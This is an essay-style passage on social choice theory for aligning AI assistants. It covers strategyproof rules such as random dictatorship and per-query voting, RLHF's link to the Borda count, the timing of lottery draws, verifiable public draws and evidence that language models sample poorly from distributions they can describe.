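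A developer could use the same method to choose policies for a shared assistant, so that a large group doesn't decide every outcome. But the robust lottery doesn't guarantee that the Condorcet winner of the whole population wins, so it loses the protection that Hoang found. It also gives small groups far more influence. If the mix of languages can be anything, 2,565 Chinese votes matter as much as 26,172 English ones, so each Chinese vote has about ten times the weight. Users choose the language of their prompts, so anyone who knew the rule could get that extra weight by writing in Chinese, while still voting honestly.

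## Strategyproof rules when preferences are linear in the AI's behaviour

Most people care about the overall pattern of a deployed assistant's answers across millions of queries. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is linear in a fixed list of features of the AI's responses. Under this assumption, more rules are strategyproof than Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows, and one ordinary model can replace random dictatorship.

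### One vector that sums up a model

For each query, the model chooses between two responses. Every response has a score on each feature, and every person has a weight for each feature. A person's utility from a response is the sum of its scores, weighted by that person's weights. The model scores responses in the same way with its own weights, then chooses between them using the Bradley–Terry formula.

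The model's *impact* is a list of numbers, one for each feature. For each query, subtract­ing the second response's score on a feature from the first's and multiplying by p − 1/2, where p is the model's chance of giving the first response, gives a product. The impact on that feature is the average of these products over all the queries users send. Multiplying the impact on each feature by a person's weight on it and adding up the results gives that person's welfare, compared with a model that tosses a coin on every query.

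Suppose half the queries ask for a drug dose and half ask for a recipe. On the dose query, the model can state the dose or refuse, and stating it adds 2 units of detail. On the recipe query, it can include or omit safety warnings, and including them adds 2 units of caution. If the model states the dose with probability p and includes the warnings with probability q, its impact is (p − ½, q − ½). Ann's weights are 4 for detail and −1 for caution, and Ben's are −1 for detail and 2 for caution.

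| Model | States the dose | Includes warnings | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss on every query | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ann's ideal | 100% | 0% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Ben's ideal | 0% | 100% | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest total welfare | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ann decides with probability 0.75, Ben with 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The possible impacts here form a square. With more queries, they form a convex shape that has more corners and is still symmetric around zero, and each person's ideal is one of its corners.

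### Menus and votes on each query

Maximizing total welfare isn't strategyproof. Ann gets 1.5 if she reports her weights honestly. If she instead reports a weight of −3 for caution, the average weight for caution becomes negative, so the model drops the warnings and she gets 2.5.

The option-set condition carries over to impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. In the table's last row, Ann's menu has four combinations, because she can make the chance of a stated dose 0% or 75% and the chance of warnings 25% or 100%. An honest report gets her the combination she likes best, and no report can add a fifth. This condition doesn't list the strategyproof rules, though, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding an explicit list as a long-standing open problem,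 even for ordinary lotteries over a few options.

They therefore study a family of rules that hold a separate vote on each query. A person's reported weights show which response they prefer on each query, so nobody has to answer the queries one by one. The designer can use any formula that turns the votes into a probability for each response, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote makes it certain. In this model, these rules are the counterpart of generalized median schemes. If Cara joins with weights of 2 and 1, majority voting on each query gives stated doses and warnings, both with certainty.

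These rules are strategyproof for the same reason that separate votes on separable issues are. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and on each query a false vote can only make the response they prefer less likely. Exaggerating a preference doesn't help, because only its direction counts.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. On each query, the chance of each response equals the total selection probability of the people who prefer it, so the vote is a weighted average.

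### Why linearity leaves room for more rules

Majority voting on each query is strategyproof here, even though it is not one of the mixtures of one-person and two-option rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. The theorem covers rules that must be strategyproof for every possible ranking, and linear utility excludes most rankings. The example has four possible fixed policies. Because utility adds up across the queries, somebody whose favourite is to state doses without warnings must like refusing doses and including warnings least. If they ranked that policy second, they would have reason to misreport under majority voting, but no weights produce such a ranking.

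Linearity also excludes people whose ideal is a compromise, such as an assistant that states the dose in 30% of cases. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen proved in 2002 that random dictatorship is again the only possibility when people strictly prefer mixtures and their ideals can lie anywhere in a convex set.

The restriction to two responses matters just as much. Suppose the dose query has a third response, such as giving the dose with a warning, whose feature scores don't lie on a straight line between those of the other two. Then every ranking of the three responses, with any strength of preference for the middle one, comes from some set of weights. Hylland's result applies to that query, so only random dictatorship is both strategyproof and unanimous. Real assistants choose among an enormous number of possible responses, so I think random dictatorship is the only part of the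 family likely to keep both properties outside the model.

### One model in place of a lottery

A literal random dictatorship would need a separately trained model for each participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of model weights can have the same expected impact as the lottery, and so give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would. Every impact strictly inside the convex shape corresponds to exactly one set of weights, ignoring changes to the weights that affect no query.

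In the example, the model has to state the dose with probability 0.75, so its weights must favour that response by ln 3, or about 1.10. Since the two responses differ by 2 units of detail, the weight for detail is 0.55. By the same calculation, the weight for caution is −0.55. If Ann and Ben both wanted the dose stated, the lottery would always select that response. No finite weight can reproduce this exactly, but a developer could get as close as they liked by increasing the weight.

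The single model matches the lottery overall, but not necessarily on each query. Suppose there are two kinds of query, and the possible responses to each differ only in detail, by 1 unit for the first kind and 3 units for the second. Ann, who wants detail, is again three times as likely as Ben to decide. The lottery gives the detailed response 75% of the time on both kinds, while the single model gives it 61% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. Ann and Ben are as well off on average as under the lottery, but someone who asks only the first kind of question gets the detailed response less often.

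Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward fitted in the usual way can even score a response above one that everyone prefers to it. The single model can give the wrong ranking on a query where everybody agrees if doing so helps it fit other queries.

### How much welfare the lottery loses

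If Ann and Ben are equally likely to decide, the expected impact is zero and both get 0, although stating doses with warnings would give Ann 1.5 and Ben 0.5. Separate votes on several issues can cause the same waste. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed selection probabilities, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare.

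The typical bad case is a small group with a very strong preference, opposed by a majority that hardly cares. Suppose one person in 100 values a response at 200 units more than the alternative, and the other 99 each prefer the alternative by 1 unit. If each person has an equal chance of deciding, the valued response appears 1% of the time. Total welfare is then about −49, compared with 0 for a coin toss and +50 if the response always appeared. Majority voting does slightly worse because it always picks the alternative.

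The loss is small when people's weights are close together. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it is at most the average distance between people's weights and the population average, multiplied by the width of the set of possible impacts.

### Four sets of real choices

To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's own choices in four datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved in a food charity each chose 45 times which organisation should receive a donation. The third was the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. The fourth was Community Alignment, a survey on AI responses by Zhang and colleagues, from which Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each. They used a language model to turn each response's text into numbers, then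 reduced these to 15 interpretable features.

The table gives the loss for a random dictatorship with equal chances, compared with the highest total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Data | Features | Choices the linear fit predicts | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
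| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

If everybody cared equally about every choice and every vote had the same margin, the loss would be one minus the margin, or 40% for Community Alignment. The real losses are smaller, mainly because margins vary and the most lopsided votes account for more of the total welfare. Still, a quarter of the achievable welfare on AI responses is a lot to give up for honesty, especially when nobody has shown that annotators are lying.

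On Community Alignment, all three main methods (maximizing total welfare, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship) leave some annotators worse off than a model that chose by coin toss would. These annotators' weights point away from the model's. Making a model more decisive helps people who broadly agree with it and hurts those who don't, so the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens. When choices are nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spreads welfare more evenly than the other two methods, since every minority gets its way some of the time.

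Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that maximizes total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. It protects the harmed annotators, but a few people whose floors are hard to satisfy account for nearly all of the loss in total welfare, so a developer could be tempted to leave them out of the process. The rule isn't strategyproof either. In the example, with a floor of zero, Ben can claim that his weight for detail is −3 instead of −1. The model then has to lower the chance of stating the dose from 100% to 83% to keep his reported welfare at zero, and his true welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

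### How much rests on the assumptions

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption of linear utility by comparing the linear fit with one that also included the square of each feature. Adding the squares clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where accuracy rose to 89.1%. It made predictions worse for food and Moral Machine. On Community Alignment, it raised accuracy to 77.3% but made the predicted probabilities less reliable. If people's utilities do include the squares, a developer who ignored them when maximizing total welfare would lose 0.9% to 4% of it.

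These results are reassuring, except for Moral Machine. The linear fit there had an average log loss (a measure of how badly predicted probabilities miss) of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. So the fitted weights poorly represent what those people wanted, and the 41.8% loss probably reflects noise as well as real disagreement.

No such test can show whether the list of features is complete. A person may also care about how answers to different queries fit together, for example by wanting the assistant to give opinions on abortion only if it also gives them on gun control. That person's preferences aren't separable, so voting on each query can give them a reason to lie. Linear weights also can't express most rankings when there are many more responses than features. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature.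 Any linear utility ranks them in that order or its reverse, so four of the six rankings are impossible.

The single model requires knowing how common each kind of query is. Voting on each query doesn't, because an honest vote is best on every query however often it comes up. The model that gives the detailed response 61% of the time on the first kind of query and 80% on the second was designed for an equal mix of the two. If the first kind makes up 90% of real use, people who want detail get only 63% of the benefit that the lottery would give them, and the proof of strategyproofness no longer covers the model.

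The first version of the paper, in August 2026, required the planner to announce in advance how likely each person is to decide, but the November revision drops this requirement. Honesty is best whatever the probabilities are, so people don't need to know them, but the probabilities must not depend on what people report. Suppose the developer picked Ann or Ben to decide according to whose ideal had the higher total reported welfare. With honest reports, Ann would decide. If Ben claimed a weight of −10 for detail, he would decide instead, and his welfare would rise from −1.5 to 1.5.

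### Pooled labels, Borda and manipulation

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, has the same expected impact as copying the choice of a random labeller on each query. If labellers always choose the response they prefer and each person supplies the same share of labels on every query, this is random dictatorship, so RLHF would be strategyproof. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that RLHF acts like the Borda count, under which people can gain by lying.

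Both results hold because predicted win rates match actual win rates at the best fit. Of the five people choosing among colours, three rank them blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue.

| Choice | People who pick the first colour | Fitted model's chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

If the three choices are equally common, the fitted model picks red in 47% of all cases, blue in 40% and green in 13%, exactly as a random labeller would, so everyone's expected welfare is the same under both. Ranking the colours by these percentages also gives the Borda order, with red first.

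Whether a false label can help the person who gives it depends on how the developer uses the fitted model. If the model keeps facing the same pairs and chooses with the fitted probabilities, it acts like a random labeller. A blue supporter who falsely picks green over red would then only make it choose green more often, which that person doesn't want. But developers usually train a model towards the highest-scoring response, which here is red, and the false label can then help blue to win. This is much closer to how RLHF works, so I don't think the random-labeller result shows that RLHF is safe from manipulation.

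Even in the favourable case, the guarantee depends on labellers being decisive. If Ann's labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, she picks the recipe with warnings about 12% of the time. If she supplies three-quarters of the labels, she gains about 0.09 by never picking it. This counts as misreporting under the definition in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), although she is only giving her preferred answer more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the departure from random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive.

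Kleine Buening and colleagues found a more serious manipulation of methods that estimate each labeller's reward separately and then maximize the sum, or the welfare of the worst-off. These methods take into account how strongly people feel, so people can exaggerate. If Ben reports −10 for detail and the developer maximizes the sum, the model stops stating doses. Ben's welfare rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while Ann's falls from 1.5 to −2.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all the welfare such a method could have achieved.

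They also prove that any strategyproof RLHF method with k labellers can be limited to 1/k of the best total welfare. With 2,387 labellers that would be 0.04%, whereas random dictatorship kept 74% on Community Alignment. These figures are compatible because the bound describes the worst possible preferences. Its proof also relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which needs queries with at least three responses.

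Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own bound by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, as in the square of impacts for Ann and Ben. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are off. With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. With real data, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per person. Voting on each query doesn't need the independence assumption, which is hard to satisfy for text because longer answers tend to be both more detailed and less concise.

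### What pairwise data cannot reveal

When every query has two responses, the share of people who prefer one is also the share who have it as their favourite, so pooled labels are enough for random dictatorship in the model. Pooled labels are not enough when there are three or more responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) with two populations, restated here in terms of drug doses.

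| Population | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | one-third refuse, warn, answer; one-third warn, refuse, answer; one-third answer, refuse, warn |
| Second | two-thirds refuse, warn, answer; one-third answer, warn, refuse |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer refusing to warning, two-thirds prefer refusing to answering, and two-thirds prefer warning to answering. Any method that uses only these percentages must therefore treat the two populations the same. But random dictatorship should choose each response a third of the time in the first population, and in the second it should refuse two-thirds of the time and never warn.

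Approximations can also be poor. Suppose every pairwise vote among M options is a tie. A method based only on these votes cannot distinguish the options, so it gives each a probability of 1/M. Yet half the population may rank the same option first and the other half rank it last. With ten options, the first half would get their favourite only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method based on pairwise percentages can guarantee every option more than 2/M of its fair share.

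An option's share of first choices can't exceed its support in its worst pairwise vote. Their own method gives each option a probability proportional to that upper limit. For both populations in the table, the limits are 2/3 for refusing and 1/3 each for warning and answering, so the model refuses half the time and warns or answers a quarter of the time each. Each option's probability is then at least three-quarters of its share of first choices in either population.

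The method isn't strategyproof. In the first population, the people who like warnings best could raise the chance of warnings from 25% to 33% by ranking refusing last, because each option would then have an upper limit of one-third. Kim and colleagues prove that a group can never gain by hiding its favourite, and that a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose, but the gains were small in their experiment, which used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and let one group at a time misreport. The group's favourite gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning from human feedback, and less than 0.1 under a version of their method that leans slightly towards options with broad support.

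A developer who wants random dictatorship can avoid the problem by asking annotators to name their favourite response, as in Community Alignment. If the developer prefers pairwise questions, it has to keep each person's answers together. Three comparisons are enough to find someone's favourite among four responses if the winner of each comparison goes on to the next.

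## One draw for all time or a new draw for each query

Random dictatorship draws one participant and adopts that person's favourite, but the developer must decide how often to draw. The developer could draw once and keep the winner's policy for good (a *one-shot lottery*), draw again for each user or conversation, or draw again for each answer (*per-query randomization*). The table shows what each choice means, over 1,000 queries, for a view that 30% of participants hold.

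| Timing | Draws | Expected answers that follow the view | Typical deviation | Chance that the view decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for all time | 1 | 300 | 458 | 70% |
| One draw per ten-query conversation | 100 | 300 | 46 | almost zero |
| One draw per query | 1,000 | 300 | about 15 | almost zero |

The view has the same average influence in every row. Under one draw, however, it decides either all 1,000 answers or none.

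### When the timing makes no difference

Suppose Ben's satisfaction is the sum of what he gets from each answer. On any one query, each participant has the same chance of deciding under all three timings, so Ben's expected satisfaction on that query is the same, and so is his expected total. This holds even though a single draw makes the answers depend on one another, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent.

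Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for incentives. If utility is linear in the features of the AI's responses, whether a rule is strategyproof depends only on its average effect. Drawing one person for everything, drawing one for each query, and using the single model that reproduces the lottery's expected welfare are therefore equivalent for strategyproofness.

Aversion to risk doesn't give people a reason to lie either. Ann's ballot counts only in the draws that pick her, so lying never raises her total.

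Her attitude to risk does affect which timing she would choose. If her satisfaction is the square root of the share of answers that follow her view, a view with a 30% chance of being drawn gives her an average satisfaction of 0.30 under a single draw and about 0.55 under per-query draws. Someone who can use the assistant only if it behaves reliably might prefer a single draw. If that person's satisfaction is the square of the share, the figures are 0.30 and 0.09.

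### Answers that depend on one another

The argument for honesty assumed that people judge each answer separately, so it can fail when they care how the answers fit together. Suppose the assistant writes two dates in one document. Ben, one of five participants, values month-first dates at 10, day-first dates at 8 and a mixture at 0. The other four want day-first dates. With a separate draw for each date, an honest ballot from Ben produces a mixture 32% of the time and is worth 5.5 to him on average. If he falsely asks for day-first dates, he gets 8. With one draw for the whole document, an honest ballot is worth 8.4 to him on average, which is more than the 8 he would get by lying.

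People may also care about the overall balance of the assistant's answers. Suppose three of five people want it always to defend nuclear power, one wants it never to, and Cara wants it to do so half the time. Per-query draws produce an average of the ballots. If Cara is honest, the assistant defends nuclear power in 70% of answers. If she claims that it never should, the figure falls to 60%, which is closer to the 50% she wants. People have the same incentive to exaggerate when a developer takes the mean of their reported peaks. A draw per user doesn't remove this incentive, because Cara cares about what other users hear.

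A one-shot lottery avoids both problems because each ballot names a complete policy. Cara's ballot matters only if the draw picks her, and then she gets exactly the mixture she asked for. So the one-shot lottery is strategyproof for any preferences over complete policies, while per-query randomization is strategyproof only if people care about each answer separately.

Drawing once per conversation is a reasonable compromise that helps keep answers consistent within a document or task. If views split 70–30 and each of ten linked answers had its own draw, all ten would come from the same side less than 3% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues worry that feedback from diverse people could make an AI's behaviour inconsistent, and a new draw for each query would make it inconsistent by design.

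### Asking again until the answer is yes

Once an assistant has told a user how to do something, it can't undo that by refusing the next request. The outcome therefore depends on whether the assistant ever agrees, and the chance of that rises with every draw.

| Share of participants who favour the permission | One draw for all time | 10 requests, new draw each time | 50 requests | 500 requests |
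|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

If 30% of people favour allowing a request and each query follows the view of one person drawn at random, a user who asks seven times has a 92% chance of being allowed at least once. Per-query randomization therefore makes the AI more permissive, since users can repeat a request until it is allowed, even when most people voted for refusal. An AI agent that automatically retries after a refusal would have the same effect without the user intending it.

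The developer could make one draw per user on each topic and keep the result. Then 5% of users would get the permission, and the others would not get it by asking again. But someone who opened 50 accounts would have a 92% chance of getting it on at least one, and a group of 50 friends who shared answers would have the same chance. The developer would also have to recognise reworded versions of the same request.

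Whether one draw or many is better therefore depends on how the harm arises. If a harmful view has a 5% chance of being drawn and a single disclosure does all the damage, the risk is 5% with one draw and close to 100% with many. If the damage occurs only when most answers are bad, for example because people can check a few bad answers against many good ones, the risk is still 5% with one draw but almost zero with many. A developer who can't tell which kind of harm to expect has a strong reason to remove dangerous options before any draw.

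### A fair chance or a fair share

The usual argument for lotteries starts with an objection to adding up utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational society should maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite his theorem to justify maximizing such a sum. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example of two people and one benefit that can't be divided. If both would gain equally, the sum is the same whether society gives the benefit to the first person or tosses a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second person a chance.

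The philosopher John Broome developed this idea in 1990, arguing that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims that can't all be met, a lottery gives each person a chance, which is a partial substitute for having the claim met.

Broome's reasoning favours a single draw only if the AI's behaviour can't be divided among views. Over 1,000 queries, the developer can give a view held by 30% of participants roughly 300 answers, which seems better than giving it a 30% chance of deciding all of them. Drawing for each query is then fair both before and after the draws, whereas a single draw is fair only beforehand, because it may leave most participants with a policy that very few of them chose.

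Newberry and Ord (2021) encounter the same problem in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where they ask how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Under *proportional chances voting*, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

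In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% of her confidence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie. She gives 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams, 10% to one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If Kira followed the theory she trusts most, she would order the pie. Under proportional chances, even a small party's votes affect the result, so every party has a reason to bargain with the others. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which none of them strongly opposes.

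This bargaining distinguishes their proposal from random dictatorship, but it also means voting for something other than one's favourite. In the earlier example, supporters of A and B made this kind of deal when they agreed to rank C first, and each side could gain by breaking it. We can assume that delegates in an imaginary parliament keep their word, but not that participants with secret ballots will.

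Newberry and Ord accept that a lottery looks less attractive once an option that almost everybody rejects has won. They propose that delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and that the option with the most votes then wins. They note that real members of parliament would see through this. Participants in a public process would too, and they would then have the same reasons to misreport their preferences as in any plurality vote.

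The timing of the draw matters in Kira's case too. If she drew a theory afresh for each dinner, without bargaining, she would have a 97% chance of eating pork at least once in a week. One draw for life would give her a 60% chance of never breaking the rule against pork.

Newberry and Ord also describe a dilemma about how much to decide at once. Suppose Ann values getting her way on a medical query at 10 and on a political one at 1, while Ben's values are the reverse. If each of them decides half the time, each gets 5.5 on average from a pair of queries. If Ann decides the medical queries and Ben the political ones, each gets 10. People can't find this trade when they make narrow decisions one at a time. They could find it by deciding the whole policy at once, but that decision may be too complicated for anyone to work through.

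If a good can be divided exactly, no draw is needed. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations among the charities that different theories recommend, in proportion to one's confidence in each theory. A new draw for each query approximates such a split, but only if people value each answer separately from the others.

### Checkerboard answers

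The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it wrong to divide a question of principle in this way, even when each side got its share. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) sets out his argument from *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose a community is evenly divided over abortion and passes a law that bans it only for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin calls this a *checkerboard* statute. Most people reject such laws, even though they reflect the division of opinion and each side should think they produce fewer injustices than total defeat would.

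Dworkin's explanation is that the state lacks *integrity*. To justify one half of the law, it has to appeal to a principle that it must reject to justify the other half. He thinks a government should treat everyone according to one coherent set of principles, even if some citizens consider those principles mistaken.

Per-query randomization produces checkerboard policies. For example, two patients with the same need ask for the same drug dose but only one gets it, and neither their circumstances nor any view about medicine explains the difference. A draw per user handles repeated asking better, but it is worse in this respect because an unlucky user gets the worse result every time. One draw for all time at least treats everyone the same.

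Westmoreland isn't convinced that integrity explains the objection. He says the argument that a checkerboard law is just assumes that justice means minimizing the number of injustices. If a state held that view, the law would express a single principle and would not lack integrity. If the state instead held that each person has rights that others' gains can't override, justice would condemn the law without any appeal to integrity.

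A defender of per-query draws could use the first half of this reply and say that the draws follow the single principle that every participant's view should have equal influence. That principle explains why the developer held a draw, but it doesn't give the refused patient a reason related to her case, and on a serious question she can fairly expect one. The objection is much weaker for tone, length or choice of examples, where getting a different answer from a neighbour's wrongs nobody.

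Conitzer and colleagues, however, give a reason to vary the answer. Any single answer to a controversial question will leave out something that matters to one side, so always giving the same one may be unfair. The assistant could instead include several views in one response, so that every user sees all of them. This works when the assistant is describing a debate, but not when the question is whether it may say something, because it either states the dose or doesn't.

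### Matching a population's spread of answers

AI researchers have arrived at something close to per-query randomization by studying how a model can reflect disagreement. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues proposed a framework with three ways to do this, which Sorensen (2025) builds on in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views that people support. *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully following a particular view when asked. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population give it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys work on all three.

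Per-query random dictatorship achieves distributional pluralism for whatever people voted on, but the two differ in purpose and often in data. Researchers usually test for distributional pluralism by comparing a model with opinion surveys, and a person's opinion may not be what they want an assistant to say. Someone may hold firm religious beliefs and still want the assistant to stay neutral about religion. Matching the model to a survey would count that person as voting for religious answers.

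Models are also bad at randomizing on request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. They also gave the model descriptions of survey respondents and asked each question 50 times per respondent. For 57% of the pairs of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer all 50 times.

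The model was better at describing the spread of the public's answers than at sampling from it. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), its single description was 0.22 from the real survey results, while the pooled answers of simulated respondents were 0.46 away. Jang and colleagues also found that, in three families of open models, the versions trained to follow instructions were worse at sampling than those without that training.

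This failure would change the voting rule. If a developer told the model to follow each view in proportion to its support and the model always followed the most popular one, the result would be plurality voting, which isn't strategyproof with three or more options. Smaller errors matter too. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, while the model uses 70%, 30% and 0%. The overall distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, but one person in ten has no influence. If the model made this error while carrying out random dictatorship, those people would have a reason to vote for their second choice.

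Training can reduce the error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, rewarded a small model for giving answers that the rest of a batch had produced too rarely. This removed 80–92% of the excess error on unseen prompts about survey opinions and draws from an urn, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points. Sorensen's *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains a model on many tasks with varied answers. The resulting models matched human and random distributions better than models without instruction training in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

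*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that needs no training on survey results. It generates perspectives for different kinds of people and combines the model's predictions for them. Its error was 8–26% lower than an earlier method's. All these tests used short lists of possible answers, so they give little evidence about open-ended text.

A developer running a vote should use an ordinary random number generator, not the model, to pick the participant, and the model should then follow that participant's stated policy. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits succeeds 75% of the time against truly random choices, but succeeded at least 97% of the time against the models. They also found that strong models can turn a random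 number supplied from outside into the right distribution. Having the model follow a participant's policy is steerable pluralism, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model told to adopt a view may change its behaviour without representing the view accurately.

### A draw that outsiders can check

A developer that runs the draw in secret can manipulate the result. If it draws ten times and publishes only the result it likes, a policy it prefers with 30% support has a 97% chance of winning. A simple public procedure prevents this for a single draw.

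1. The developer numbers the ballots and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a ballot.
2. It announces a formula for turning a random number into a ballot number, and names a future source that it doesn't control, such as a national lottery result or a public service that issues random numbers at fixed times.
3. When the number appears, anybody can apply the formula. The developer publishes the list, without names, so that people can check it against the fingerprint and find their own ballots.

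Per-query draws need a different method, because a public number for every query would be impractical. The developer could publish a fingerprint of a secret key, then compute each draw from the key, the user's account and the query number. At the end of each month it would reveal the key so that users could recompute their draws. Replacing the query number with the topic would give each user one draw per topic.

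Neither method shows that the ballots came from real people or that the model follows the draw. With a new draw for each query, outsiders can test whether the model follows the draws by counting how many answers express each view. About 340 answers are enough to distinguish a 30% share from a 25% share, allowing for two standard errors. With one draw for all time, they would compare the assistant's behaviour with the winner's published policy.

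### Whether the losers would accept the result

Even if everyone can check a draw, the losers may not accept it. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski considers why people who lose an election obey the winners instead of fighting. He first imagines that a coin toss picks the government. The losers would do better in the short run by rebelling, but if they have a good enough chance of winning later tosses, they do better by waiting. If one draw settles the matter for all time, the losers have no later draw to wait for.

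Suppose that in each period the winning side gets a value of 0.8 from the assistant and the losing side gets 0.2, and that people value each period 10% less than the one before. A group with a 30% chance in every draw has just lost. If the draw is never repeated, the group can expect a total value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 from this period on. If there is a new draw each period, it can expect about 3.6. If abandoning the shared assistant or campaigning to overturn the result is worth 3, the group accepts the repeated draws but rejects the single one.

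Przeworski also explains why societies vote instead of tossing coins. Losers learn from an election roughly how many people they would face if they resisted. But if a lottery is drawn only once and a policy with 30% support wins, the published ballots show the other 70% that they are the majority, and they will probably press the developer or the government to cancel the result. His argument concerns rival political forces that might use violence, so it applies only partly to users of an assistant, who can often switch to another product more easily than they could rebel.

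A new draw every year would give losing views another chance without giving different users different answers on the same day. Over ten years, a 30% view would have a 97% chance of winning at least once, and a 5% view would have a 40% chance. A year is long enough for an irreversible permission to cause damage.
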